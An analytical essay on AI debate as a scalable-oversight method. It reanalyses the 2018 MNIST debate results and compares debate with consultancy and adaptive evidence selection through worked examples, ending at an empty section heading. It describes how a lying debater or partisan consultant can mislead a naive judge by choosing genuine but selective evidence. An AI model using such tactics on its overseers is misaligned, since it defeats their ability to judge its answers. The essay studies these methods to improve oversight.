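# Does AI debate improve judgment through the contest or through the choice of evidence?

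## What is AI debate, and what did its first experiment measure?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for rival answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems whose work a human could no longer evaluate alone. The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how to give accurate feedback to a system that knows more or reasons better than whoever gives it.

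In a debate, both agents see a question and each states an answer (the answers may be the same). They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, and neither gains by going easy on its opponent.

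Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge then only has to settle the last disputed point, without surveying every destination or comparing beaches with mountains.

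Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent trained to win should end up telling the truth, because an equally able opponent could expose a false answer. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings but not others, though they also use computational complexity theory to argue what ideal players could achieve.

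Debate in this original sense is a training method. Once trained, an agent can state its answer without a debate. *Research update*, a progress report from a team that trains language models on debate games, says that many people who have heard of AIs debating miss this. As a shortcut, however, much of the experimental work stages debates without training the debaters on the results, and counts how often the judge reaches the right verdict.

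Some questions depend on more material than a judge can examine, such as a vast image or a whole library of web pages. For these cases, Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small pieces of the material as they argue, provided the pieces are genuine. Without such evidence, debate can be useless, as when two agents argue over whether a coin landed heads and nobody uncovers the coin. The judge in such a debate watches a contest and also receives a sample of the evidence, chosen by agents who could see all of it, and either could improve the verdict.

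Separating the effect of the contest from the effect of the choice of evidence requires a comparison in which somebody selects evidence and nobody objects. The usual one is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared with debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. In the assigned form, a coin flip picks the answer, so the adviser defends the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's allowance of text and quotations per round so that the judge had as much to read as in a debate. They intended the setup as a worst case, in which an expert argues equally hard whether or not it is right.

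That makes it a rather easy baseline to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede about their own comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed open consultancy as the better baseline. In this setup, the adviser picks its own side and is trained to be as convincing as possible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for preferring it. There is still no critic, but the adviser doesn't have to argue for a falsehood.

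If well-chosen evidence explains the gain from debate, a simpler method with one adviser, or with none, may do as well. The gain would then no longer be evidence for the safety argument for having an opponent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, base that argument on the expectation that an adversarial structure rewards honesty.

### The MNIST game

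The first experiment used images instead of language because dialogue systems in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate. Irving and colleagues chose MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Machines can easily recognise these digits when they see them, so the researchers made the task hard by showing the judge only 4 or 6 pixels, while the two debaters saw the whole image. This gave the debaters more knowledge than the judge, as a substitute for more ability. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), likens the full image to information beyond human scale and each pixel to one point in a conversation.

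The researchers first built the judge, a small convolutional network, which is a common type of neural network for images. Its input was two grids. One marked which pixels had been revealed, and the other held their brightness, with zeros everywhere else. For each training image, the researchers chose the revealed pixels at random from the nonzero ones, which make up the pen stroke. They trained one judge on 6 pixels per image for 30,000 batches of 128 images, and another on 4 pixels per image for 50,000 batches. Given random pixels, the 6-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the 4-pixel judge 48.2%. Guessing among the ten digits would be right about 10% of the time.

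Irving and colleagues then froze the judge, so it did not learn from the debates it decided, and it had never been trained on pixels chosen with a purpose. They froze it because training it alongside the players would require the true labels during the game, and debate is meant to work without them. As a result, the judge treated every pixel as if it had been chosen at random. It saw only the pixels, not which player had revealed each one or what either player was claiming.

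The researchers assigned one player to defend the true digit and the other to lie. The players took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until they had revealed 4 or 6 in total, so each chose half of what the judge saw. Neither could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. In OpenAI's example, the image shows a 5, and the liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6 just as well. The honest player replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

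Both players chose their moves using Monte Carlo tree search rather than a trained network. This technique, which comes from game-playing programs, explores the possible continuations of a game by playing many of them through to the end. Before each move, the search ran 10,000 of these trial games, called rollouts. Each rollout ended in a complete set of revealed pixels, which the judge scored. After the rollouts, the player made the move that the search had visited most often.

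This gave both players almost unrestricted access to the judge they were trying to sway, on the image in dispute. Irving and colleagues describe it as the limiting case of debaters that make no generalisation errors. But an honest player with that much access can find pixels that push this particular network towards the right digit whether or not a person would find them telling, just as a liar can find pixels that push it towards a wrong one.

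### Two ways of keeping score

Irving and colleagues ran the game under two rules. Under one, precommitment, the liar names its false digit before the first pixel and has to stick to it. The judge's network gives each of the ten digits a logit (the raw number behind its probability), and the claimed digit with the higher logit wins. The researchers played the precommitment game for each of the nine possible lies on every image, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. Taking the best of nine noisy searches rewards the liar for luck, so they averaged three games with different random seeds for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate falls slightly, from 88.9% to 87.7% with 6 pixels and from 85.2% to 83.8% with 4.

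Without precommitment, the liar does not name a digit. The judge picks whichever of the ten digits it scores highest, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong.

| Pixels shown | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
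| 4 | Mean of both orders | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean of both orders | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the best-known result, the precommitted mean, debate raised accuracy from the judge's 59.4% to 88.9%, a gain of 29.5 percentage points. With the smaller budget, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%, a gain of 37.0 points.

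The order of play matters a good deal when the liar has not precommitted. The second player has an advantage because it picks the last pixel and can respond to everything before it. With 4 pixels and no precommitment, an honest player who moves first wins 51.0% of the time, less than three points above what random pixels achieve. If the liar moves first, the honest player wins 68.4% of the time. In real use, nobody would know which player was honest, so the mean of the two figures is fairer to quote. Precommitment shrinks the effect of order to about three points.

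### Why the headline comparison is uneven

The two headline figures come from different tests. The judge gives digit k a score s(k, m) when it sees the set of pixels m, and y is the true digit. On random pixels, the judge does a ten-way classification, so it is right only if s(y, m) is larger than s(k, m) for all nine false digits k. Debate without precommitment applies the same test to pixels the players chose.

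Debate with precommitment requires less of the honest player. Each false digit k gets its own game, which ends with its own set of pixels, m_k, and the honest player needs only s(y, m_k) to be larger than s(k, m_k). It can reveal evidence against an 8 in one game and use different pixels against a 9 in another, so it doesn't need a single set that defeats every rival. The honest player would still win if some third digit outscored both of the claimed ones, so 88.9% is not the rate at which the judge's own best guess is right.

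With perfect play, precommitment cannot make the game harder for the honest player, even though the liar needs to win only one of the nine precommitted games. Any strategy that ranks the true digit above all nine others also beats each of them individually. An honest player who can win without precommitment can therefore win all nine precommitted games with the same strategy, and may be able to win them on images where it would lose without precommitment.

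The like-for-like comparison is between random pixels and debate without precommitment. Accuracy rises 11.5 points with 4 pixels (from 48.2% to 59.7%) and 15.0 points with 6 (from 59.4% to 74.4%). Precommitment accounts for the rest of the headline gain, which is 25.5 of 37.0 points with 4 pixels (more than two thirds) and 14.5 of 29.5 points with 6 (about half).

Irving and colleagues regard precommitment as closer to debate as they intend it, where an agent that abandons its answer halfway through has lost. They also think the result suggests why short debates can work, because declaring a position in advance reduces what the other side has to answer. The honest player learns from the rival claim which confusion to clear up, and one could count this as a benefit of having an opponent. But an honest adviser working alone could use the same hint if someone gave it the rival digit, and the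 researchers did not test this.

The table also isn't enough to work out what random pixels would have scored under the precommitted rule. If all nine comparisons shared one random set of pixels, the score would equal the ten-way figure, because the true digit beats every rival on the same pixels exactly when it ranks first. If each lie got a new random set, as each lie gets a new game in the debate, the score could be higher or lower. Nine draws give nine chances of a set that favors the lie, but averaging over several draws would remove some of that luck. A judge that faced only one false digit, picked at random, would be right half the time by guessing, instead of one time in ten. The experiment didn't test random pixels under any of these two-label rules.

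### What the players could not do

The game also tests the claim about lying, but only in a limited way. The players make no statements beyond naming a digit, and every pixel is genuine, so neither side can catch the other in a falsehood about the evidence. An opponent can only add pixels of its own.

The same paper describes a second game, in which refutation plays a larger part. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They may say anything they like, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the rectangle, and the argument narrows until it reaches a pixel on which they disagree. Bob's presence lets Alice credibly describe the colour of many pixels without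 revealing them, because he could reveal his one pixel to expose a false description, and his failure to do so counts as agreement. Irving and colleagues report that lying in this game is extremely difficult, but they played it only informally and left proper trials for later, so the paper's numbers all come from the game with the digits.

### The missing baselines

Random selection is a weak baseline for that game. Anyone who had to identify a digit from six pixels would want to choose them, using each one to decide on the next, but the 2018 experiment did not test a judge that did this. A fair test would need some care, because players may reveal only nonzero pixels, a rule that requires someone to have seen the image. A judge choosing for itself would sometimes pick black background pixels, though these can be informative too. Irving and colleagues found that successful lies clustered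 on 8 and 9 (a 5 is easily mistaken for an 8, and a 4 for a 9). They suggested that the rule was probably to blame, since an honest player could otherwise refute an 8 by showing black where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment also lacks a run in which one informed agent chooses all the pixels. If the judge could be sure that this agent was honest, and its search was good enough, the agent would do at least as well as the honest player does in the debate, because it could always pick the pixels that the liar would have picked and could usually pick better ones. Since the honest player is assigned the truth, the liar can only hinder the judge. OpenAI's explanation of the result fits this reading. The company reasoned that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie, so six pixels "chosen half honestly and half maliciously" beat six random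 ones. This explains why informed selection helps, but it gives the liar no useful role and suggests that six honest pixels would have been better still.

An opponent may help when nobody knows whether the adviser is honest. A lone liar could use the whole pixel budget to support the false digit, while a liar in a debate controls only half of it and faces a reply. Measuring how much that reply helps requires a comparison with a consultant who may be on either side, with the same budget and the same judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a later image experiment that adds a consultant who picks its own answer.

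## What could the gain from debate consist of?

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. There are several other ways to choose what the judge sees within the same budget, and comparing them one at a time can show where a gain comes from. Here, a feature is any piece of the input that someone can reveal separately, such as a pixel, a block of pixels, a test result or a quotation. The budget is the limit on the number of features the judge may see in one case, or on their total cost.

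Part of the gain may come from finding evidence. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy in reading-comprehension experiments weakens when the judge can read the passage too.

### Choosing before seeing and choosing after

A doctor who orders two tests chooses them without knowing their results, though the first result can guide the choice of the second. A lawyer who shows a jury two pages from a file chose them after reading the whole file. The doctor and the jury each end up with two pieces of evidence, but they should interpret their evidence differently because of how it was chosen.

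Machine-learning researchers call the doctor's problem active feature acquisition. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the chooser as a policy π(S, x_S), where S is the set of features observed so far and x_S is their values. The next choice can depend on those values but not on anything still hidden. The lawyer is an informed selector, whose choice σ(x) can depend on the whole input x.

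In *Dynamic Instance-Wise Classification in Correlated Feature Spaces*, Warahena Liyanage, Zois and Chelmis (2021) distinguish their method from instance-wise feature selection, a family of methods for explaining a model's predictions. The two are easy to confuse because both can pick different features for every case. But instance-wise feature selection needs every feature value of a case before it selects any, while their method examines one feature at a time and decides after each whether another is worth examining.

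An informed selector who wants to help can do at least as well as the doctor, since it could ignore its extra knowledge and make the same choices she would. But its choices are harder to interpret. The doctor picks the second test using only results already revealed, so her choice gives no information about the true answer y beyond the results themselves, and P(y | x_S, S chosen) = P(y | x_S). The lawyer's choice depends on pages the jury has not seen, so the jury should consider why the lawyer chose these two pages.

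In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) assume a naive judge in their mathematical model of debate. This judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but ignores the possibility that somebody selected the features strategically. The frozen judge of 2018 was naive in the same way. A sceptical judge, by contrast, also draws conclusions from what the selector left out.

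### A ladder of selectors

The table lists six ways to fill one budget, starting with the least informed.

| Who fills the budget | What the chooser has seen | What the step from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing | (starting point) |
| One fixed set for all cases | Past cases | Knowing which features usually matter |
| The judge, adaptively | Past cases and the features already bought | Reacting to the case at hand |
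| A helpful informed selector | The whole input | Seeing before choosing |
| A consultant | The whole input | Having an answer to defend |
| Two opponents | The whole input and each other's moves | The contest |

If A stands for the judge's accuracy under each arrangement, the total gain is the sum of the steps:

A(debate) − A(random) = [A(fixed) − A(random)] + [A(adaptive) − A(fixed)] + [A(helpful) − A(adaptive)] + [A(consultant) − A(helpful)] + [A(debate) − A(consultant)]

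If the judge stays the same and the choices at each stage are the best possible, none of the first three brackets can be negative. The best fixed set is at least as good as the average random one, an adaptive policy can use that fixed set, and a helpful selector can copy the adaptive policy. In practice a bracket can be negative, for example when a badly trained adaptive policy chooses worse than a good fixed set.

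The bracket for the consultant is normally zero or negative, since a helpful selector could have shown the judge anything the consultant shows. This makes the bracket for the contest harder to interpret. If a partisan consultant lowers accuracy by 20 points and an opponent restores them, the bracket for the contest is 20 points, although the judge is no better off than with the helpful selector. An open consultant will usually lower accuracy less than an assigned one, so the opponent will have less to restore.

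Nobody could count on a helpful selector in practice, but the comparison should include one because it shows how much a judge can gain from good evidence alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a similar series of steps for problems in which nothing is hidden from the judge. The judge model first solves the problem alone, then sees a proposed answer, then reads a defence of that answer, and finally hears from a critic. Those steps add arguments, whereas the steps in the table change who picks the evidence.

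An experiment with written passages fills in several of the rows. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used multiple-choice questions from two sets of English exams, RACE and DREAM, and assigned one agent to each answer option. Each agent quoted the sentence it expected to help its answer most. People then answered 100 questions from each set using only the quoted sentences, which made up about a fifth of the passage. For comparison, other people answered from sentences chosen in other ways.

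| What people read | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| The opening sentences | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| The sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences picked by a person with no answer to defend | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences from competing agents (eight versions) | 65.7–73.2% | 70.0–83.8% |
| The full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

The opening sentences are close to a fixed set. Replacing them with the sentences most similar to the question, by a simple comparison of word vectors, adds 7.9 points on RACE and 10.6 on DREAM without any contest. A person with no side to take does about as well as the best of the eight competing versions, 0.3 points better on RACE and 1.5 points worse on DREAM. Neither difference means much, because each dataset has 100 questions and the best version was picked after the fact. Most of the competing versions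 did worse than that person on both datasets.

The table has no row for a consultant, but Perez and colleagues also tested single agents that each quoted one sentence for an assigned answer. On RACE, the most persuasive of these agents raised the share of people choosing the right answer from 52.5% to 74.6% when it argued for that answer. When it argued for a wrong answer, it raised the share choosing that answer from 15.8% to 31.1%. The effect was somewhat larger for right answers, at 22.1 percentage points compared with 15.3.

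### Four confounds

Even a full ladder can mislead if something else changes between the rows, such as the number of looks that go into an answer. A judge's verdict on two random cells is noisy, but the average of its verdicts on a thousand random pairs may be quite accurate, even though nobody selected the cells. An agent that chooses its answer by working out how the judge would react to many possible displays gets some of the benefit of that averaging. If debate is then compared with a judge who gets one random look, this benefit will seem to come from the debate.

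Multi-agent debate is a different activity, in which several language models discuss a question cooperatively and then vote, with no judge and no opposed interests. Averaging over several answers explains most of its gain. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared it with a vote taken before any discussion. Across seven benchmarks, the vote without discussion scored higher on average for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, a vote of five copies 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups 73.8%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

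Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief works like a tally. The agent starts with a total weight of W, with a share p on the right answer, and gives the right answer with probability p. It then hears n answers, c of them right, and adds each to the tally. Its new share is (pW + c)/(W + n). If the other agents also have a share of p, the expected value of c is np, and the expected new share is (pW + np)/(W + n) = p. Discussion can raise or lower an individual agent's belief in the right answer, but on average it leaves that belief unchanged. A process with this property is called a martingale.

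The martingale result depends on the agents being alike and every answer counting equally. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that interaction can beat a majority vote under other conditions. At least one agent must start with a response that fits the true explanation better than any rival explanation, and discussion can then amplify that response. A debate in which one side can reveal a decisive pixel is more like this case than like an exchange of votes alone. The martingale result therefore doesn't count against debate before a judge, but it is a good reason to include a baseline that averages many random looks.

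The set of possible answers can also change between rows, as it did in 2018, when precommitment cut the judge's choice from ten digits to two. The options alone can be informative. People in the RACE test saw four options and no passage, yet they answered correctly 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Every row of a ladder should therefore offer the judge the same options, and if the debate reveals which rival answer is being defended, the other selectors should have that information too.

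Part of the gain could also come from training the judge. Some methods for acquiring features train the model that selects features together with the model that makes predictions, and Schütz and colleagues warn that this mixes gains from better selection with gains from better prediction. For such methods, they compute one prediction with the method's own predictor and another with an external classifier available to every method, and they base their main comparisons on the external classifier. A frozen judge serves the same purpose in a debate experiment, since it is the same in every condition. But it is also naive and may misread evidence that someone chose for a purpose. A protocol-trained judge, which has learned from its own protocol's evidence, can correct for this. Its higher score may then reflect better reading as well as better evidence. Testing each judge on the other protocols'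 evidence would help separate the two effects.

Finally, the agents may not search equally hard. An agent that tries 10,000 displays against the judge will usually find a more persuasive one than an agent that tries 100, and debate uses two agents while consultancy uses one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that adding a second independent consultant on coding problems did not close the gap to debate. However, this check covered only two pairings of models, and in one of them debate had no lead over a single consultant.

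More search also doesn't always produce better evidence. On RACE, Perez and colleagues compared an agent that tried every sentence on a judge model with agents that had only learned to predict how the model would react. People chose the searching agent's answer 38.4% of the time and the best predicting agent's answer 42.0% of the time. The researchers suspect that exhaustive search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the model but wouldn't sway a person.

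### One decisive cell

Three cases, simple enough to work by hand, show how much the steps of the ladder can vary. Each has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the judge may see two features. The judge picks the answer that looks more likely, or tosses a coin if the two look equally likely. Every feature is genuine, and in a debate each side reveals one.

Suppose an input has ten cells. One cell, at a random position, shows the right answer, and the other nine are blank. A judge that picks two cells without help finds the useful one with probability 0.2 and otherwise guesses, so its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Looking at a fixed pair of cells gives the same accuracy. So does picking the second cell after seeing the first, because a blank cell gives no information about which of the others is useful.

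A helpful informed selector shows the useful cell and brings accuracy to 1.00. Debate also reaches 1.00, because the honest side reveals the cell and the liar has only blanks to show.

An assigned consultant defends the truth half the time and reveals the cell. The other half of the time, it defends the wrong answer and shows two blanks. A naive judge who sees two blanks guesses at random, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A sceptical judge who knows which answer the consultant is defending reasons that a consultant with proof would have shown it. This judge picks the other answer when it sees two blanks, and so is always right.

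Even a naive judge reaches an accuracy of 1.00 with an open consultant. The consultant is certain to win if it argues for the truth and has only an even chance if it argues for the falsehood, so it argues for the truth.

In this case, having an opponent adds 0.25 if the alternative is an assigned consultant and a naive judge, but nothing if the judge is sceptical or the consultant is free to choose. The improvement over the judge's own choice, from 0.60 to 1.00, comes entirely from letting somebody look at the evidence before choosing from it.

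### Three witnesses

Now suppose the evidence comes from three witnesses, each of whom independently names the right answer with probability 0.7. The judge can hear two. Both are right with probability 0.49, and they disagree with probability 0.42, in which case the judge tosses a coin. Accuracy is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70, no better than hearing one witness. Choosing the second witness after hearing the first makes no difference, because the witnesses are interchangeable.

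A judge who heard all three would follow the majority. The numbers of right witnesses have these probabilities:

| Witnesses who are right | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.343 | 0.441 | 0.189 | 0.027 |

The majority of the three witnesses is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. A selector who sees the three statements but does not know the true answer can achieve the same accuracy by presenting two witnesses from the majority.

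A selector that does know the answer can do better still. When only one witness is right, it presents that witness together with one who is wrong, and the judge, who guesses between them, is right half the time. This adds 0.189 × 0.5 = 0.0945 and brings accuracy to 0.8785. A judge who heard all three witnesses would reach only 0.784, so the difference comes from the selector's knowledge of the answer. The same can happen in any experiment that tells a helpful agent the correct label, so such experiments need the accuracy on the full evidence as a reference point.

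When the coin assigns a consultant the true answer, the judge's accuracy is 0.8785, because the consultant makes the same choices as the selector who knows the answer. When the coin assigns it the false answer, the consultant presents two mistaken witnesses if there are at least two. The judge is then right only if all three witnesses are right, or if two are right and the tie-breaking coin toss favors the truth. The total probability of these cases is 0.343 + 0.2205 = 0.5635. A naive judge's average accuracy over the two assignments is 0.721.

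A sceptical judge can recover the full 0.784. If the consultant presents two witnesses for its side, that side has the majority. If it presents one for and one against, it had no second supporting witness, so the majority is on the other side. Even a naive judge reaches 0.784 with an open consultant, because the side with two witnesses is easier to defend.

Debate gives the judge an accuracy of 0.658, which is worse than two random witnesses. Whenever the three witnesses disagree, each side presents one who supports it, the two cancel, and the judge has to guess. All three are right with probability 0.343 and they disagree with probability 0.63, so accuracy is 0.343 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.658. Scepticism doesn't help, because the judge sees one witness on each side whichever side has the third.

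With an assigned consultant, a naive judge and a helpful selector who does not know the answer, the steps come out as follows.

| Step | One decisive cell | Three witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random to fixed set | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed set to adaptive choice | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive choice to helpful selector | +0.400 | +0.084 |
| Helpful selector to consultant | −0.250 | −0.063 |
| Consultant to debate | +0.250 | −0.063 |
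| Total | +0.400 | −0.042 |

The contest undoes the consultant's damage in one column and doubles it in the other, even though the agents follow the same rules and the judge reads just as naively in both. The results differ because almost any witness has a counterpart on the other side, while a decisive cell has none.

### Strong and weak evidence

Most pieces of evidence are not decisive, and they differ in strength. Log-odds are a convenient way to add them up. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to its rival's, so zero means the two are equally likely. Kovařík and Carey show that if the features are independent once the answer is known, each adds its own amount to the log-odds. A feature that adds 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, one that adds 2 by about 7.4, and one that adds 0.5 by about 1.6.

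Suppose the truth has one cell worth 3 and four cells worth 0.5 each, and the falsehood has two cells worth 2 each. The full evidence favours the truth by 5 to 4, a lead of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. The judge is naive and sees two cells.

An open consultant compares the best display for each side. It can show 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 for the truth and 2 + 2 = 4 for the falsehood, so it picks the falsehood, and the judge believes it. Both cells it shows are real, but the small items supporting the truth do not fit into the budget. A helpful selector would have shown the 3 and a 0.5 and led the judge to the truth.

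In a debate, the honest side reveals its 3 and the liar reveals a 2, so the judge leans towards the truth by 1, the same as with the full evidence. Having an opponent helps here in the way Irving and colleagues hoped, because the liar can reveal only one cell and the judge also sees the strongest item against the liar.

Averaging over random pairs of cells also finds the truth in this case, without any agents. A single random pair favours the truth 57% of the time (12 of the 21 possible pairs). The log-odds of the seven cells sum to 1, so each cell averages 1/7 and a pair averages 2/7 in favour of the truth. When evidence adds up in this way, the average over random pairs is always a scaled-down version of the total, so it favours the same answer as the full evidence. However, the lead can be very small. If the same seven cells were mixed with 993 blank ones, the average would favour the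 truth by only 0.002, and small errors in the judge's scoring could easily outweigh it.

Debate is not guaranteed to agree with the full evidence. Suppose instead that the truth has two cells worth 2 each, the falsehood has one cell worth 3, and all other cells are blank. The full evidence again favours the truth by 1. In a debate, the honest side can show only one of its cells, so the judge sees 2 against 3 and sides with the liar. An open consultant can show both cells for the truth (4 against 3) and picks the right answer.

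Under Kovařík and Carey's general rule for independent evidence, the error in the judge's final log-odds is the difference between what the two sides have left unrevealed. In the example with seven cells, the truth has four items worth 0.5 each left over and the falsehood has one worth 2. These balance, so the judge reaches the same log-odds as with the full evidence. In the reversed example, the truth has an item worth 2 left over and the falsehood has nothing, so the judge's log-odds are off by 2, enough to turn the truth's lead of 1 into a deficit of 1.

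## How should a judge value a piece of evidence it has not yet seen?

A judge that chooses its own evidence must commit to a feature before seeing what it shows, so it can only compare what the features might show. The standard method, which goes back to Ronald Howard's decision analysis paper *Information Value Theory* (1966), is to value each feature by how much it is expected to improve the decision.

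Suppose the judge has seen the features in S, with values x_S, and must take a decision d that pays u(d, y) if the true answer is y. The value of information of feature a, at cost c_a, is

V(a) = E[max_d E[u(d, y) | x_S, x_a]] − max_d E[u(d, y) | x_S] − c_a

The value of seeing a feature is the best payoff the judge can expect after seeing it, averaged over what it might show, minus the best payoff the judge can expect now. This value is never negative, because the judge could always ignore what it sees. It is zero if the same decision would be best whatever the feature showed.

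In most of the experiments in this field, the decision is to name an answer, which pays 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Value of information, before costs, then becomes expected error reduction, the expected rise in accuracy:

R(a) = E[max_y P(y | x_S, x_a)] − max_y P(y | x_S)

A common alternative measures uncertainty instead of accuracy. The entropy of the answer, in bits, is

H(y | x_S) = −Σ_y P(y | x_S) log₂ P(y | x_S)

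Entropy is 0 when the judge is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely. Conditional mutual information is the expected drop in entropy from one more feature:

I(y; x_a | x_S) = H(y | x_S) − E[H(y | x_S, x_a)]

*A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) derives expected error reduction and mutual information from one formula, the expected fall in the judge's loss after it sees one more feature. If the judge loses 1 for each wrong answer, the formula gives expected error reduction. If the judge instead states a probability for every answer and loses −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one, the formula gives mutual information. Mutual information is therefore also a value of information, but for a judge scored on the probabilities it states.

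### Two tests that the criteria rank differently

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the judge gives one of them a probability of 0.8. The judge can choose one of two tests. Test A will move that probability to 1.0 or 0.6, with equal probability. Test B will move it to 0.9 with probability 0.833, and to 0.3 otherwise.

| | Before any test | After test A | After test B |
|---|---|---|---|
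| Expected entropy | 0.722 bits | 0.485 bits | 0.538 bits |
| Mutual information | | 0.236 bits | 0.184 bits |
| Expected accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.867 |
| Expected error reduction | | 0 | 0.067 |

Mutual information is higher for test A, which settles the question half the time. But test A never changes the verdict, because the judge gives the same answer whether the probability rises to 1.0 or falls to 0.6. The judge's accuracy therefore stays at 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. Test B sometimes lowers the probability to 0.3. The judge then switches to the other answer and is right 70% of the time, so overall accuracy rises to 0.833 × 0.9 + 0.167 × 0.7 = 0.867.

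Test B is the better choice for a judge that must name an answer after a single test, but the ranking can change when other decisions are available. Suppose the judge may also refer the case to an expert, for a guaranteed payoff of 0.85. Before any test, referral is the best option. After test A, the judge names the answer if it is certain and refers the case otherwise, for an average payoff of 0.925. After test B, it names the answer if the probability is 0.9 and refers the case if the probability is 0.3, for an average of 0.892. Test A therefore adds 0.075 to the payoff from referring without a test, and test B adds 0.042.

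Costs can change the ranking too. Many methods divide mutual information by the feature's cost, and test B would then rank above test A if test A cost 50% more than test B.

The criterion for choosing evidence can matter a good deal when the evidence is noisy. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, simulated people who chose between pairs of lotteries according to one of four economic theories, with some randomness in their choices. Each method picked which lotteries to offer next to identify the theory. Over 1,000 simulated cases, picking lotteries by mutual information worked better than picking them at random, while picking them by value of information worked significantly worse.

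### When looking one step ahead is enough

If the judge uses any of these criteria to pick one feature at a time, its choices are myopic, because it values each feature as if it were the last one it would see. Planning the whole sequence of features would be better, but there are usually far too many possible sequences to compare. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) identified a condition under which a one-step rule comes close to the best plan.

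Let f be the value of the features collected so far, and let Δ(a | x_S) be the expected increase in f from adding feature a. The value f is adaptive monotone if Δ(a | x_S) is never negative. It is adaptive submodular if a feature's expected benefit never grows as the judge learns more, so that

Δ(a | x_S) ≥ Δ(a | x_T) whenever the observations x_T include all of x_S

Golovin and Krause give the example of sensors that may fail independently. As more working sensors cover a building, the extra area the next one is expected to cover can only shrink.

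Under these two conditions, a rule that always picks the feature with the largest Δ achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best possible policy using the same number of features. Suppose the best policy uses k features. At any step, the k largest values of Δ add up to at least the remaining gap between the rule and the best policy, so the largest Δ is at least 1/k of that gap. After k steps, the expected gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is less than 1/e. If the rule may use twice as many features as the best policy, the guarantee rises to 86%.

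The guarantee doesn't cover the judge's usual criteria, entropy reduction and accuracy. Aronsson and colleagues note that neither is adaptive submodular. For entropy reduction, this remains true even when the features are independent once the answer is known.

The condition fails in the earlier example of three witnesses who are each right 70% of the time. After the first witness has spoken, hearing either of the others adds nothing to expected accuracy. But if the second contradicts the first, the judge's expected accuracy falls to 0.5, and hearing the third raises it to 0.7. The value of hearing the third witness has therefore risen from zero to 0.2. If hearing another witness carries any penalty, a judge that uses expected error reduction will stop after the first and never discover that the third could help.

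Mutual information is less short-sighted here. By this measure, a second witness is worth 0.100 bits, so the judge has a reason to continue. Mutual information still breaks the condition, because the value of a third witness rises to 0.119 bits when the second contradicts the first.

### When looking one step ahead fails

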